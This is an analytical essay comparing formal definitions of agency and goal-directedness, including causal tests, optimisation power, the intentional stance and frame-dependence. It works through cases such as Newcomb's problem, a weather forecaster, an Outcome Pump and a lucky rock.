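Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. Two of these are that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes, and that only decisions have rules that respond for the sake of their effects. Two more are that agents always choose the best available rule given the other agents' rules, and that they break ties in a fixed order. Without the assumption about ties, a mouse with nothing to gain might change direction for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake this for a response.

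Few real animals or people always choose the best rule, as the forecaster's 740 correct days show. But Kenton and colleagues regard the fifth assumption as the one most likely to exclude interesting cases. It requires that each agent have at least one decision that causally leads to one of its own goals, and that separate agents not share a goal. If a person and a robot share a goal, for example, the procedure counts them as a single agent.

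They also report that the procedure can fail when an agent's decision does not affect that agent's own goal. In their example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's payoff. The procedure wrongly classifies the first agent's choice and payoff as chance variables.

In an everyday version, Ruth and Bill share a yard with room for one vehicle on each side. Ruth parks her low car first. Bill parks his van later, in the dark, on whichever side he has learned is usually free. Ruth cares only about keeping the van away from her window on the left. Moving her car on a single evening doesn't affect her view, because Bill parks by habit. But if she always parks on the left, Bill learns to park on the right, and her view stays clear.

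Ruth's decision rule therefore influences her view through Bill's rule, though none of her individual decisions does. Kenton and colleagues believe the graph with mechanism variables describes such cases correctly, and the error comes from the step that labels the variables. Their assumptions rule out the case where Ruth uses this influence. An agent who takes Bill's habit as given has no reason to prefer either side. They leave open which agents would learn to exploit such a path, and how to extend the procedure to cover them.

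### Newcomb's problem without the thousand dollars

Newcomb's predictor plays the same role as Bill. It responds to the chooser's decision rule, and its response determines whether she gets the million. In the usual problem, her decision also has a small direct effect, because taking the transparent box gets her $1,000. Emptying that box removes this effect. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, so what follows is a new application of their conditions.

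The chooser can still take one box or both, but her choice no longer affects how much money she gets. The graph has a single arrow between ordinary variables, from the prediction to the money. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the chooser is evidential, meaning she judges each option by what it would be evidence of. One-boxing is worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $10,000, so she takes one box. If the payoff rule is reversed, and the million is there only when the predictor expects two-boxing, the values swap and she takes both.

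Her decision rule therefore responds to the payoff rule. The end condition holds because nothing comes after the money. The effect condition requires her to stop responding once her decision has no effects. Her decision already has none and she still responds, so the condition fails and her choice counts as a chance variable, like the size of the sponge.

A stricter version of the experiment gives the same result for a different reason. In Kenton and colleagues' full procedure, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding all the others fixed, including the predictor's. If the experimenter sets the prediction by coin toss and the chooser knows this, her choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, so she has no reason to respond to the payoff rule. That leaves no arrow to test, and the procedure again classifies her choice as a chance variable.

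With one cent in the transparent box, the chooser's decision slightly affects how much money she gets. To apply the effect condition, the experimenter must make the money independent of everything that normally affects it, including the prediction. The chooser then has nothing to gain from either option, so she stops responding and meets the condition. Her choice now counts as a decision with money as its goal, even though she still takes one box and leaves the cent behind.

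The result changes again if the modeller uses a separate variable for the contents of each box. When the million doesn't depend on the prediction, the chooser takes the cent if she can, and she stops trying to get it once her choice has no effect on it. The cent therefore meets both conditions, but the million still fails the effect condition.

| Transparent box | How the model records the money | What the procedure makes of her choice | Goal it identifies |
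|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | As a total | Chance | None |
| One cent | As a total | Decision | All the money |
| One cent | Each box separately | Decision | The cent |

In all three rows the same chooser takes one box for the same reason, which is that doing so is evidence of the million.

### Whether "chance" is the right answer

There is a good case for the verdict on the empty box. Kenton and colleagues want to distinguish effects that a system pursues from those it merely happens to have, and this chooser's decision has no effect on the money. If someone pushed her hand towards the second box, she would be neither richer nor poorer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat this verdict as one that any good measure should give. They prove that, on their own measure, a system has zero goal-directedness towards any goal its decisions can't affect. They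 acknowledge, however, that this relies on a view that is common but not universal in philosophy, that pursuing a goal means having a particular causal effect.

The argument against the label "chance" is that it puts the chooser in the same category as a coin. Unlike a coin, she considers the payoff rule, works out which choice goes with the million, and changes her choice when the rule changes. The sponge also responds, but it does not compare options. Kenton and colleagues' procedure has no separate category for something that chooses for the sake of an outcome it cannot affect.

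Part of this objection disappears if the label applies to a variable in one model, not to a person. MacDermott and colleagues make the same allowance for a Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, but he could still walk around his garden. The Newcomb chooser would likewise be an agent in any model that included something she can control, such as her lunch. The procedure implies only that she cannot use her choice to control whether the million is in the box, not that nobody is choosing.

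That seems the right conclusion about the empty box, but the procedure doesn't reach it reliably. One cent is enough for it to classify the whole sum as her goal, although she has no more control over the million than before. The theorem doesn't cover this chooser, because it assumes that agents respond to the causal effects of their choices, and an evential chooser also responds to correlations. Recording the boxes separately shows more clearly that her decision controls only the cent, but it obscures the fact that she gives up the cent for the million.

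### Treating the decision rule as the cause

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intervening on the output of a chooser's decision function instead of on her bodily movement, which suggests a repair. If the predictor examines her decision rule, we can include the rule in the graph as an ordinary variable, with one arrow to her decision and another to the prediction. The rule then affects the money, even though the decision does not. Setting the rule to one-boxing before the examination gives an average of $990,000, and setting it to two-boxing gives $10,000.

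The rule now needs its own mechanism, which is whatever determines the rule she has. A coach might train her to take one box because of how the predictor pays. The coach would train her to take two if the payoff rule were reversed, and would have no reason to prefer either if her rule didn't affect the prediction. Both conditions hold, so the choice of rule is a decision with the money as its goal. Her act in front of the boxes is still a chance variable, because she is only carrying out her training.

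This is the creation-process argument again, with the coach in place of the thermostat's designers. Like the original, it can identify an agent only where something adapted the rule in time to affect the outcome, so it doesn't help when the predictor uses only age and education.

She could be her own coach if she played repeatedly. Suppose she plays on 200 days and uses a random device that has her take one box with 90% probability on each of the first 100 days and 10% probability on each of the second 100. The predictor knows the device's setting but not each day's result, and it puts in the million with the same probability that she takes one box.

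| | Days she took one box | Million there | Days she took both | Million there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 days | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Second 100 days | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All 200 days | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

The chance of the million was 90% in the first period and 10% in the second, whether she took one box or both. A learner who compares individual choices within a period therefore finds no difference in how often they come with the million. One who pools all 200 days finds the million on 82% of one-box days and 18% of two-box days. The pooled correlation misrepresents the effect of any single choice, but it does reflect the fact that a higher setting on the device causes the predictor to put in the million more often.

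Whether a learner ends up responding to the payoff rule can therefore depend on how it learns. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, develops models that start from the learning process. In one example, a learner repeatedly picks among options with different rewards, and its policy at each step depends on the previous policy, the last choice and the reward it brought. Once the learning settles, a modeller can replace the individual steps with a single arrow from the way rewards arise to the final policy. This arrow summarises many small updates, and the modeller can ask which of the learner's influences those updates reflect. According to Ånestrand, the resulting model describes goal-directed behaviour only under certain conditions.

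This repair does not work for identical twins, because the same rule runs on two computers. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. A physical one changes only one program, so the rule has no influence on what the twin sends. If a programmer chose the source code before copying it, the procedure would identify the programmer's choice as a decision, but neither program can make that choice while it is deliberating.

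Ånestrand uses the same kind of arrow for logical connections between twin programs as for causal connections. This makes the programs' agreement easy to represent. But Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and set, and nobody knows how to carry out a logical intervention.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) criticise this because the procedure finds no agent if the same mouse is modelled with the cheese's position as an ordinary variable. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their alternative works with an ordinary causal graph and gives a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness.

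To calculate it, one supposes that a system pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill. For each degree of skill, the model of its behaviour is the most random policy that achieves that much success. One then finds which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and subtracts the accuracy of pure guessing from the accuracy of that policy.

Suppose a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its score is

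0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero. (A mouse that always goes *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, since avoiding cheese so consistently is unlikely to be an accident.)

The forecaster in the original record, who predicted rain on 90% of low-pressure days and dry weather on 90% of high-pressure days, would score about 0.37 for accuracy. She would score zero for causing rain, because no way of forecasting makes rain more likely, so assuming she is trying to cause it predicts her forecasts no better than guessing. The Newcomb chooser with an empty transparent box scores zero for the same reason, however consistently she takes one box.

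The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on programs that had to cross a small grid towards a goal area without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to two, the score of the best policy for the goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

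A rock that fits a pipe by luck can still appear purposeful on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose the rock could have been too small, too large or exactly right, and it happened to be exactly right. It then gets the highest possible score for three options, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by asking what would have happened with a wider pipe. MacDermott and colleagues call the lack of such comparisons their measure's main drawback, and suggest that calculating it under interventions might help.

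Jørgensen and colleagues keep the mechanism variables but change what counts as an agent. They count a decision rule as an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if it meets that standard whatever the other mechanisms are. Their usual standard is that no other rule would do better at achieving the goal. This definition would make everything an agent, because any behaviour is ideal for a goal that gives every outcome the same value. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

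This definition does not require that a decision influence its goal. In the Newcomb problem with the empty transparent box, no rule does better than any other when the prediction is fixed, so the evidential chooser meets the standard automatically. Her behaviour also changes with the payoff rule, which makes her a non-trivial agent pursuing money. But the forecaster then qualifies as a non-trivial agent pursuing rain, and also as one pursuing drought, because no other way of forecasting would bring more of either and her forecasts change when the weather does.

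## Definitions of agency that look only at results or behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires experiments on a system, but other definitions of optimisers and agents require less. They rely on how improbable a result is, on whether a system recovers from disturbances, or on how well a goal describes its behaviour. Most of them don't mention causal influence, so they could in principle cover an optimiser that has none. They could also wrongly include a rock whose result was due to luck.

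### Improbable results

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed judging an optimiser by how small a target it hits. His measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and the probability of each without optimisation. If outcomes at least as good as the actual one have a total probability of p, the optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits. Each extra bit means a result at least this good was half as likely without optimisation.

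Without help, the mother in the burning building would escape in 5 cases in 1,000, so her escape scores log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. The score is the same whether a robot carries her out, the Outcome Pump resets time unless she escapes, or she is lucky. The experimenter who discards the failures afterwards keeps 50 records that score 7.6 bits each. A reader could tell that nothing had improved anyone's chances only by also seeing the 9,950 fires she discarded. The rock that happens to block a pipe scores 6.6 bits if one rock in 100 would fit.

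Yudkowsky required more than a high score before calling something an optimiser. Its supposed goal also had to improve our predictions by enough to justify the extra complexity, and no simpler description could do as well. A goal is worth mentioning when we can predict where something will end up but not how it will get there. A coin under a pump set to heads needs no goal, because we can just say that it always lands heads. A goal helps with a pump set to save the mother, because we can predict that she will get out but not whether a firefighter or an explosion will do it. The lucky rock has blocked only one pipe, so there is almost nothing for a goal to help us predict.

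One reader objected that the measure is based on how rarely chance would do as well, and leaves out how likely an optimiser would be to produce the same result. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance does as well only once in 1,024 tries. Another reader complained that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. A pump that really replays time needs 200 fires on average to get the mother out, and a good robot needs one, but both score 7.6 bits.

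The score also depends on what we take to happen without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a "default distribution", which can describe what happens either if nobody acts or after some standard action. Suppose an evidential chooser plays Newcomb's problem 100 times with nothing in the transparent box, and finds the million 99 times. If half the public take one box, a player picked at random finds the million half the time, so her result scores about 93 bits compared with the public. If the default is instead that somebody makes her choose at random after each prediction, the million would still be there about 99 times, so she scores less than half a bit. The first score includes everything that goes along with being a one-boxer, while the second includes only what her choice causes.

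The weather forecaster is a simpler case. Whatever she forecasts, rain on at least 500 days out of 1,000 scores about one bit, which is typical of chance. Her forecasts score about 178 bits compared with guessing if they are right on 740 days. She therefore scores highly for accuracy and not for rain, but a barometer that was right on as many days would get the same score.

*Optimization*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes an optimisation process as one that searches for actions it predicts will hit an improbable target. This adds a condition about how the result comes about, and it would exclude the pump, which doesn't predict anything. But the page also treats natural selection as an optimiser, and natural selection doesn't predict anything either.

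### Recovering from disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by robustness instead of improbability. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its "basin of attraction", towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate will still arrive at 1.414 if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a fence.

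This definition excludes the lucky rock, which won't return to the pipe if someone knocks it out. It also excludes the series of fires from which the experimenter later discards the failures, because nothing in those fires draws the mother towards the street. Anyone can check this by watching the next fire.

A building with an Outcome Pump passes this test easily. If someone moves the mother to another room or locks the front door, she still gets out. But the pump is hard to test fairly, because it also selects which disturbances happen after the owner switches it on. Suppose an experimenter plans to bar every exit at minute two, and would ordinarily succeed 99 times in 100. With the pump running, he fails every time, perhaps because he trips on the stairs or forgets his keys. The building then looks more robust than it is, because the disturbances that would have trapped the mother never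 happen.

Flint applies the definition to whole systems and denies that we can always divide them into a part that optimises and a part it acts on. A tree grows towards its full size even if someone cuts off branches, but no part of it is doing the optimising. A man trying to make money needs his liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

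The evidential chooser may be in the same position as the liver. If somebody moves the money before the prediction, the predictor still puts the million in the box for a known one-boxer. The chooser, predictor and boxes together therefore tend towards a full box, at least against this kind of disturbance. Her decision rule is necessary for this, but on Flint's view that does not necessarily make her the optimiser.

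Flint's definition also leaves out a system's history. Natural selection may explain why trees exist, but it does not drive the growth of any particular tree. A tree that formed by chance would be just as much an optimising system.

### Which description is shorter

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If both kinds are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

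P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. The averages can give more weight to shorter descriptions.

In one test of the formula, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the formula gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

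A falling stone is a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, since its rule and its goal are equally easy to state. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, only reacts to each position, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a full account of its responses, which would fill many pages with numbers.

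The forecaster is another borderline case. Without a description of her behaviour, recording 1,000 forecasts takes 1,000 bits. The device description "she announces rain when the pressure is low and dry weather when it is high, with one exception in ten" reduces this to 469 bits. The agent description "she tries to be right and makes a mistake one time in ten" gives the same predictions and the same 469 bits, so the result depends on which description is shorter. "She tries to make it rain" saves no bits, because all forecasts serve that goal equally well. The method can therefore distinguish the goal of accuracy from the goal of rain without an experiment, but only because the observer already knows that forecasts don't affect the weather.

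An observer needs the same kind of knowledge to judge the evidential chooser. Orseau and colleagues' formulas represent the environment as the probability of each observation given the earlier observations and actions. If the observer estimates these probabilities from records of ordinary play, the million follows one-boxing 99% of the time, and the chooser seems very good at getting money. If the observer estimates them by forcing players' choices, the choice makes no difference, and the goal of getting money doesn't help predict the chooser's behaviour. The formulas work with either set of probabilities.

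The method works less well on filtered records. Suppose an observer treats the building as the system and reads records of 50 fires in which the mother got out. Assuming that the building "aims" at her escape saves 7.6 bits per fire, or 382 bits in total, which is more than enough to offset the bits needed to state the goal. The saving is the same whether a pump was running or somebody threw away the records of failures. The second explanation is also short and fits the records equally well, so an observer who considers it has to judge by how plausible each explanation was beforehand.

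### A goal for every behaviour

A more basic difficulty is that every behaviour fits some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove this for systems they call transducers. A transducer gives a probability for each possible output, and after each input and output it becomes another transducer, which gives the probabilities for the next step. The definition covers only external behaviour.

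An observer interprets a transducer as an agent by imagining an environment for it and a success signal that the transducer can't see. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to bring about success at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the transducer supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be a trivial one in which success is equally likely whatever the system does. A deterministic system also has an environment in which its behaviour is the only best one. The observer can construct this environment by supposing that any other behaviour would make success impossible. A rock, for example, can be interpreted as believing that it will fail unless it lies still. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because if tossing a coin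 between worms and bread were the angler's best policy, always using worms would be just as good.

Defining success as succeeding "at least once" oddly affects which beliefs an observer can attribute to a system. Suppose a woman has sent an urgent message that had a 0.9 probability of getting through, and she will never learn whether it did. If it got through, nothing she does now matters, so she should act as though it had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always interpret an optimal system as updating its beliefs by conditioning on what it observes and on not having succeeded yet, whereas the angler's nephew conditioned on success by keeping only the successes.

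In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same three researchers question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. Their theorem rules out the simplest version of this test, in which a system is an agent if its behaviour is ideal for some goal. But a goal tailored to a system's every move takes about as long to state as the moves themselves, so describing the system as an agent is no shorter than describing it as a device. Orseau and colleagues can therefore keep their test as long as they penalise long descriptions or restrict the goals, as they did with the four balloons. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has no way to rank interpretations, and suspect that the answer lies in systems' limited resources.

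Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a similar result for systems that keep a quantity under control. An observer can always interpret such a system as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings, though the beliefs may be trivial.

Observers who can attribute any beliefs to an agent can redescribe every case of acausal dependence as causal optimisation by somebody who is mistaken. They can say that the evidential chooser takes one box because she thinks this puts the million there. They could even say that the forecaster is trying to make it rain, if they suppose she believes that announcing rain brings rain when the pressure is low and that announcing dry weather brings rain when the pressure is high. These interpretations fit the behaviour, but they are wrong about people who know that their choices have no such effects.

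The framework does exclude processes whose output depends on inputs that arrive later, because a transducer's output can't depend on them. A building with an Outcome Pump can be such a process. Suppose any gas main explosion would happen at minute two, and a firefighter could not reach the door before minute four. At minute three, a neighbour whose choice the pump can't affect either locks the door or leaves it open. The probability of the explosion is 100% if she is going to lock it and 80% if she isn't.

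### Effects at a distance

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, proposed another way to deal with a rock whose "goal" is to do whatever it does. He counts only optimisation of things far away, meaning those separated from the system by many steps in a causal graph. Someone planning a party for next month acts on it through invitations, replies and shopping. Most details, such as how air molecules bounce off the host's hair, make no difference to the party, but the date on the invitations affects it a great deal. Wentworth suggests defining a system's actions as the few facts about it that still matter far away.

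He also answers an objection to this. One can turn any distant goal into a nearby one by scoring each action by the expected value of its distant result, E[u(X) | do(A)], where A is the action and u(X) is the value of the result, so optimisation at a distance always looks like optimisation of one's own actions. But the reverse need not hold, because some ways of scoring actions correspond to no distant goal.

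The "do" in this formula refers to intervention, so Wentworth's proposal is not purely about results. It excludes the forecaster's supposed pursuit of rain and the chooser's pursuit of the million, since neither affects the outcome, even indirectly. Whether it also excludes the pump depends on how the pump works. If time replays, a chain of steps leads from the sensors to the reset and on to the next fire. If failed histories never happen, no steps connect the pump to the gas main, and it is unclear what distance would mean.

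Wentworth had not yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't. One reader also thought that telling people from rocks was easy, and that the hard part was recognising an agent that pursues its goals badly.

### The verdicts side by side

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on the causal test. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the pump, but the pump itself fails the test, as a thermostat does, because its rule is fixed.

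The gas main does better. With the pump running, it explodes in 80% of fires. If an experimenter rebuilds the house so that an explosion would throw the mother into the cellar instead of the street, the explosions stop. If explosions make no difference to whether she gets out, they return to their usual 4 in 1,000 and no longer respond to anything that affects her escape. These are the responses that the test requires of a decision and its goal. The explosion therefore counts as a decision aimed at her escape, although the gas main considers nothing. (If the model includes the pump's sensors, the goal is a report of her escape and not the escape itself.)

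The experimenter who discards failures could get the same answer by mistake. In the records she keeps, explosions are also common when they would throw people into the street and absent when they would throw people into the cellar. The pattern disappears when she counts all the fires.

The table shows what each definition implies about a particular goal, assuming that the causal test uses all the fires and the evidential chooser's transparent box is empty.

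| Case and supposed goal | Optimisation power | Optimising system | Agent or device | Formal intentional stance | Optimisation at a distance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot: the mother's escape | 7.6 bits | Yes | Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building with an Outcome Pump: her escape | 7.6 bits | Yes | Agent | Not always covered | Unclear | Yes |
| Fires with failures discarded: her escape | 7.6 bits per record kept | No | Agent, judging by the records kept | Yes | No | No |
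| Lucky rock: a blocked pipe | 6.6 bits | No | Device | Yes | No | No |
| Forecaster: rain | 1 bit, as by chance | No | Not for this goal | Yes | No | No |
| Evidential chooser: the million | 93 bits or under 1 | Only together with the predictor | Depends on how the observer models the game | Yes | No | No |

The six definitions agree only about the robot. Much of their disagreement about the pump and the discarded fires comes from using different evidence. Finished histories look the same in both cases, so optimisation power and the comparison of descriptions can't distinguish them, but interfering with a fire does.

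More evidence of this kind would not settle the case of the evidential chooser. Everyone can agree that one-boxers usually find the million and that forcing someone's choice doesn't change whether the money is there, but the definitions differ over which of these facts matters.

### Whether the frame decides

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame we choose. The paper requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. When a person explores a room with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of staying at 20 °C, unless we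 have a principle for ruling out such goals. We must also decide whether a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs counts as adapting.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. If every system is an agent in some frames but not others, it seems meaningless to ask whether the forecaster or the pump is one.

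*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) suggests a reply. It also defines agency relative to choices, such as how far ahead to look and what counts as outside the system, but it compares systems only under the same choices. These comparisons are still informative. If we use the same variables for a sponge and a lucky rock, then regardless of the observer, widening the pipe makes the sponge expand but leaves the rock unchanged.

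The word "frame" comes from physics, where a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. Physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to the other, so speed isn't arbitrary even though it depends on the frame. Nobody has a comparable rule for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves both the mathematical definition of a frame and the question of how to choose one to future work, though it mentions predictive power as a possible criterion.

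This gap is often harmless. The forecaster is an agent with respect to accuracy but not with respect to rain, and these are answers to different questions. The evidential chooser is a harder case. Under the causal test, whether the million is part of her goal depends on whether the modeller records her money as a total or box by box. We need a reason to prefer one record, and predictive power is unlikely to provide it, since both predict her choice equally well.

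### History, mechanism and initiative

Kagan and colleagues prefer to look inside the system. They argue that behaviour can mislead, because a good poker player may lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike may work differently. They distinguish systems that merely react, systems that transform information according to fixed rules, and systems whose rules change because of their own past activity. In their view, only the third kind can be an agent, though they don't claim that every such system is one.

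This condition doesn't mention outcomes, so an evidential chooser who learns from experience could be an agent even if she affects nothing. It excludes the barometer and the pump because their rules are fixed. The boundary is not entirely clear, however. The paper lists ordinary on/off thermostats among systems that merely react, but it lists "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, among those that transform information.

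Other recent work also objects to judging by outputs alone. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness in court with a recording of the same testimony. The words are identical, but only the witness is answerable to norms of truthfulness. The paper argues from this that an AI system could behave just like an agent without being one, and that the resemblance breaks down in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. But if so, a sufficiently varied test of behaviour would reveal the difference. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves agency for systems that deliberate using a model of the world, but accepts that different fields may need different definitions.

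Mechanism and history are separate criteria for agency. The lucky rock and the one that a plumber chose for its size can be identical except in their histories. A copy of the forecaster's brain that formed by chance would deliberate as she does but would have no history of learning. A definition that requires a suitable history therefore excludes the copy, and one that requires a suitable mechanism excludes the plumber's rock.

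Some researchers require an agent to initiate its own acts. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) describes this as one of three conditions in the "enactive" tradition in cognitive science. The other two are that the agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings and acts according to its own goals and norms. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that the intentional stance and Kenton and colleagues' test model agents from outside, and so can't explain how an act begins.

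Ohmura and colleagues propose a model with two levels. Physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, determine a set of higher-level functions. A separate list specifies an equation that these functions should satisfy, for example that applying two of them in either order gives the same result. When the functions don't satisfy the equation, the system adjusts its physical quantities to reduce the error. A rule changes the list from time to time, which creates a new error and starts a new movement. Ohmura and colleagues identify this rule with the "I" that initiates acts.

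They stress that the list can change independently of the physical quantities below it. But a working version would have to store the list in neurons or computer memory, so the list would be physical too. It is independent only of the quantities the model assigns to the lower level. Whether an act begins inside the agent therefore depends partly on how the modeller divides the system.

A criterion of initiative would treat the evidential chooser and the rescue robot alike, provided each sets its own targets, because starting an act doesn't require that the act affect the desired outcome. It would exclude the gas main, which explodes because of a leak and a spark even when a pump makes the explosion likely. But it doesn't settle what the chooser is doing when she takes one box, since she initiates that act for the sake of the million, yet nothing she initiates puts the million there.
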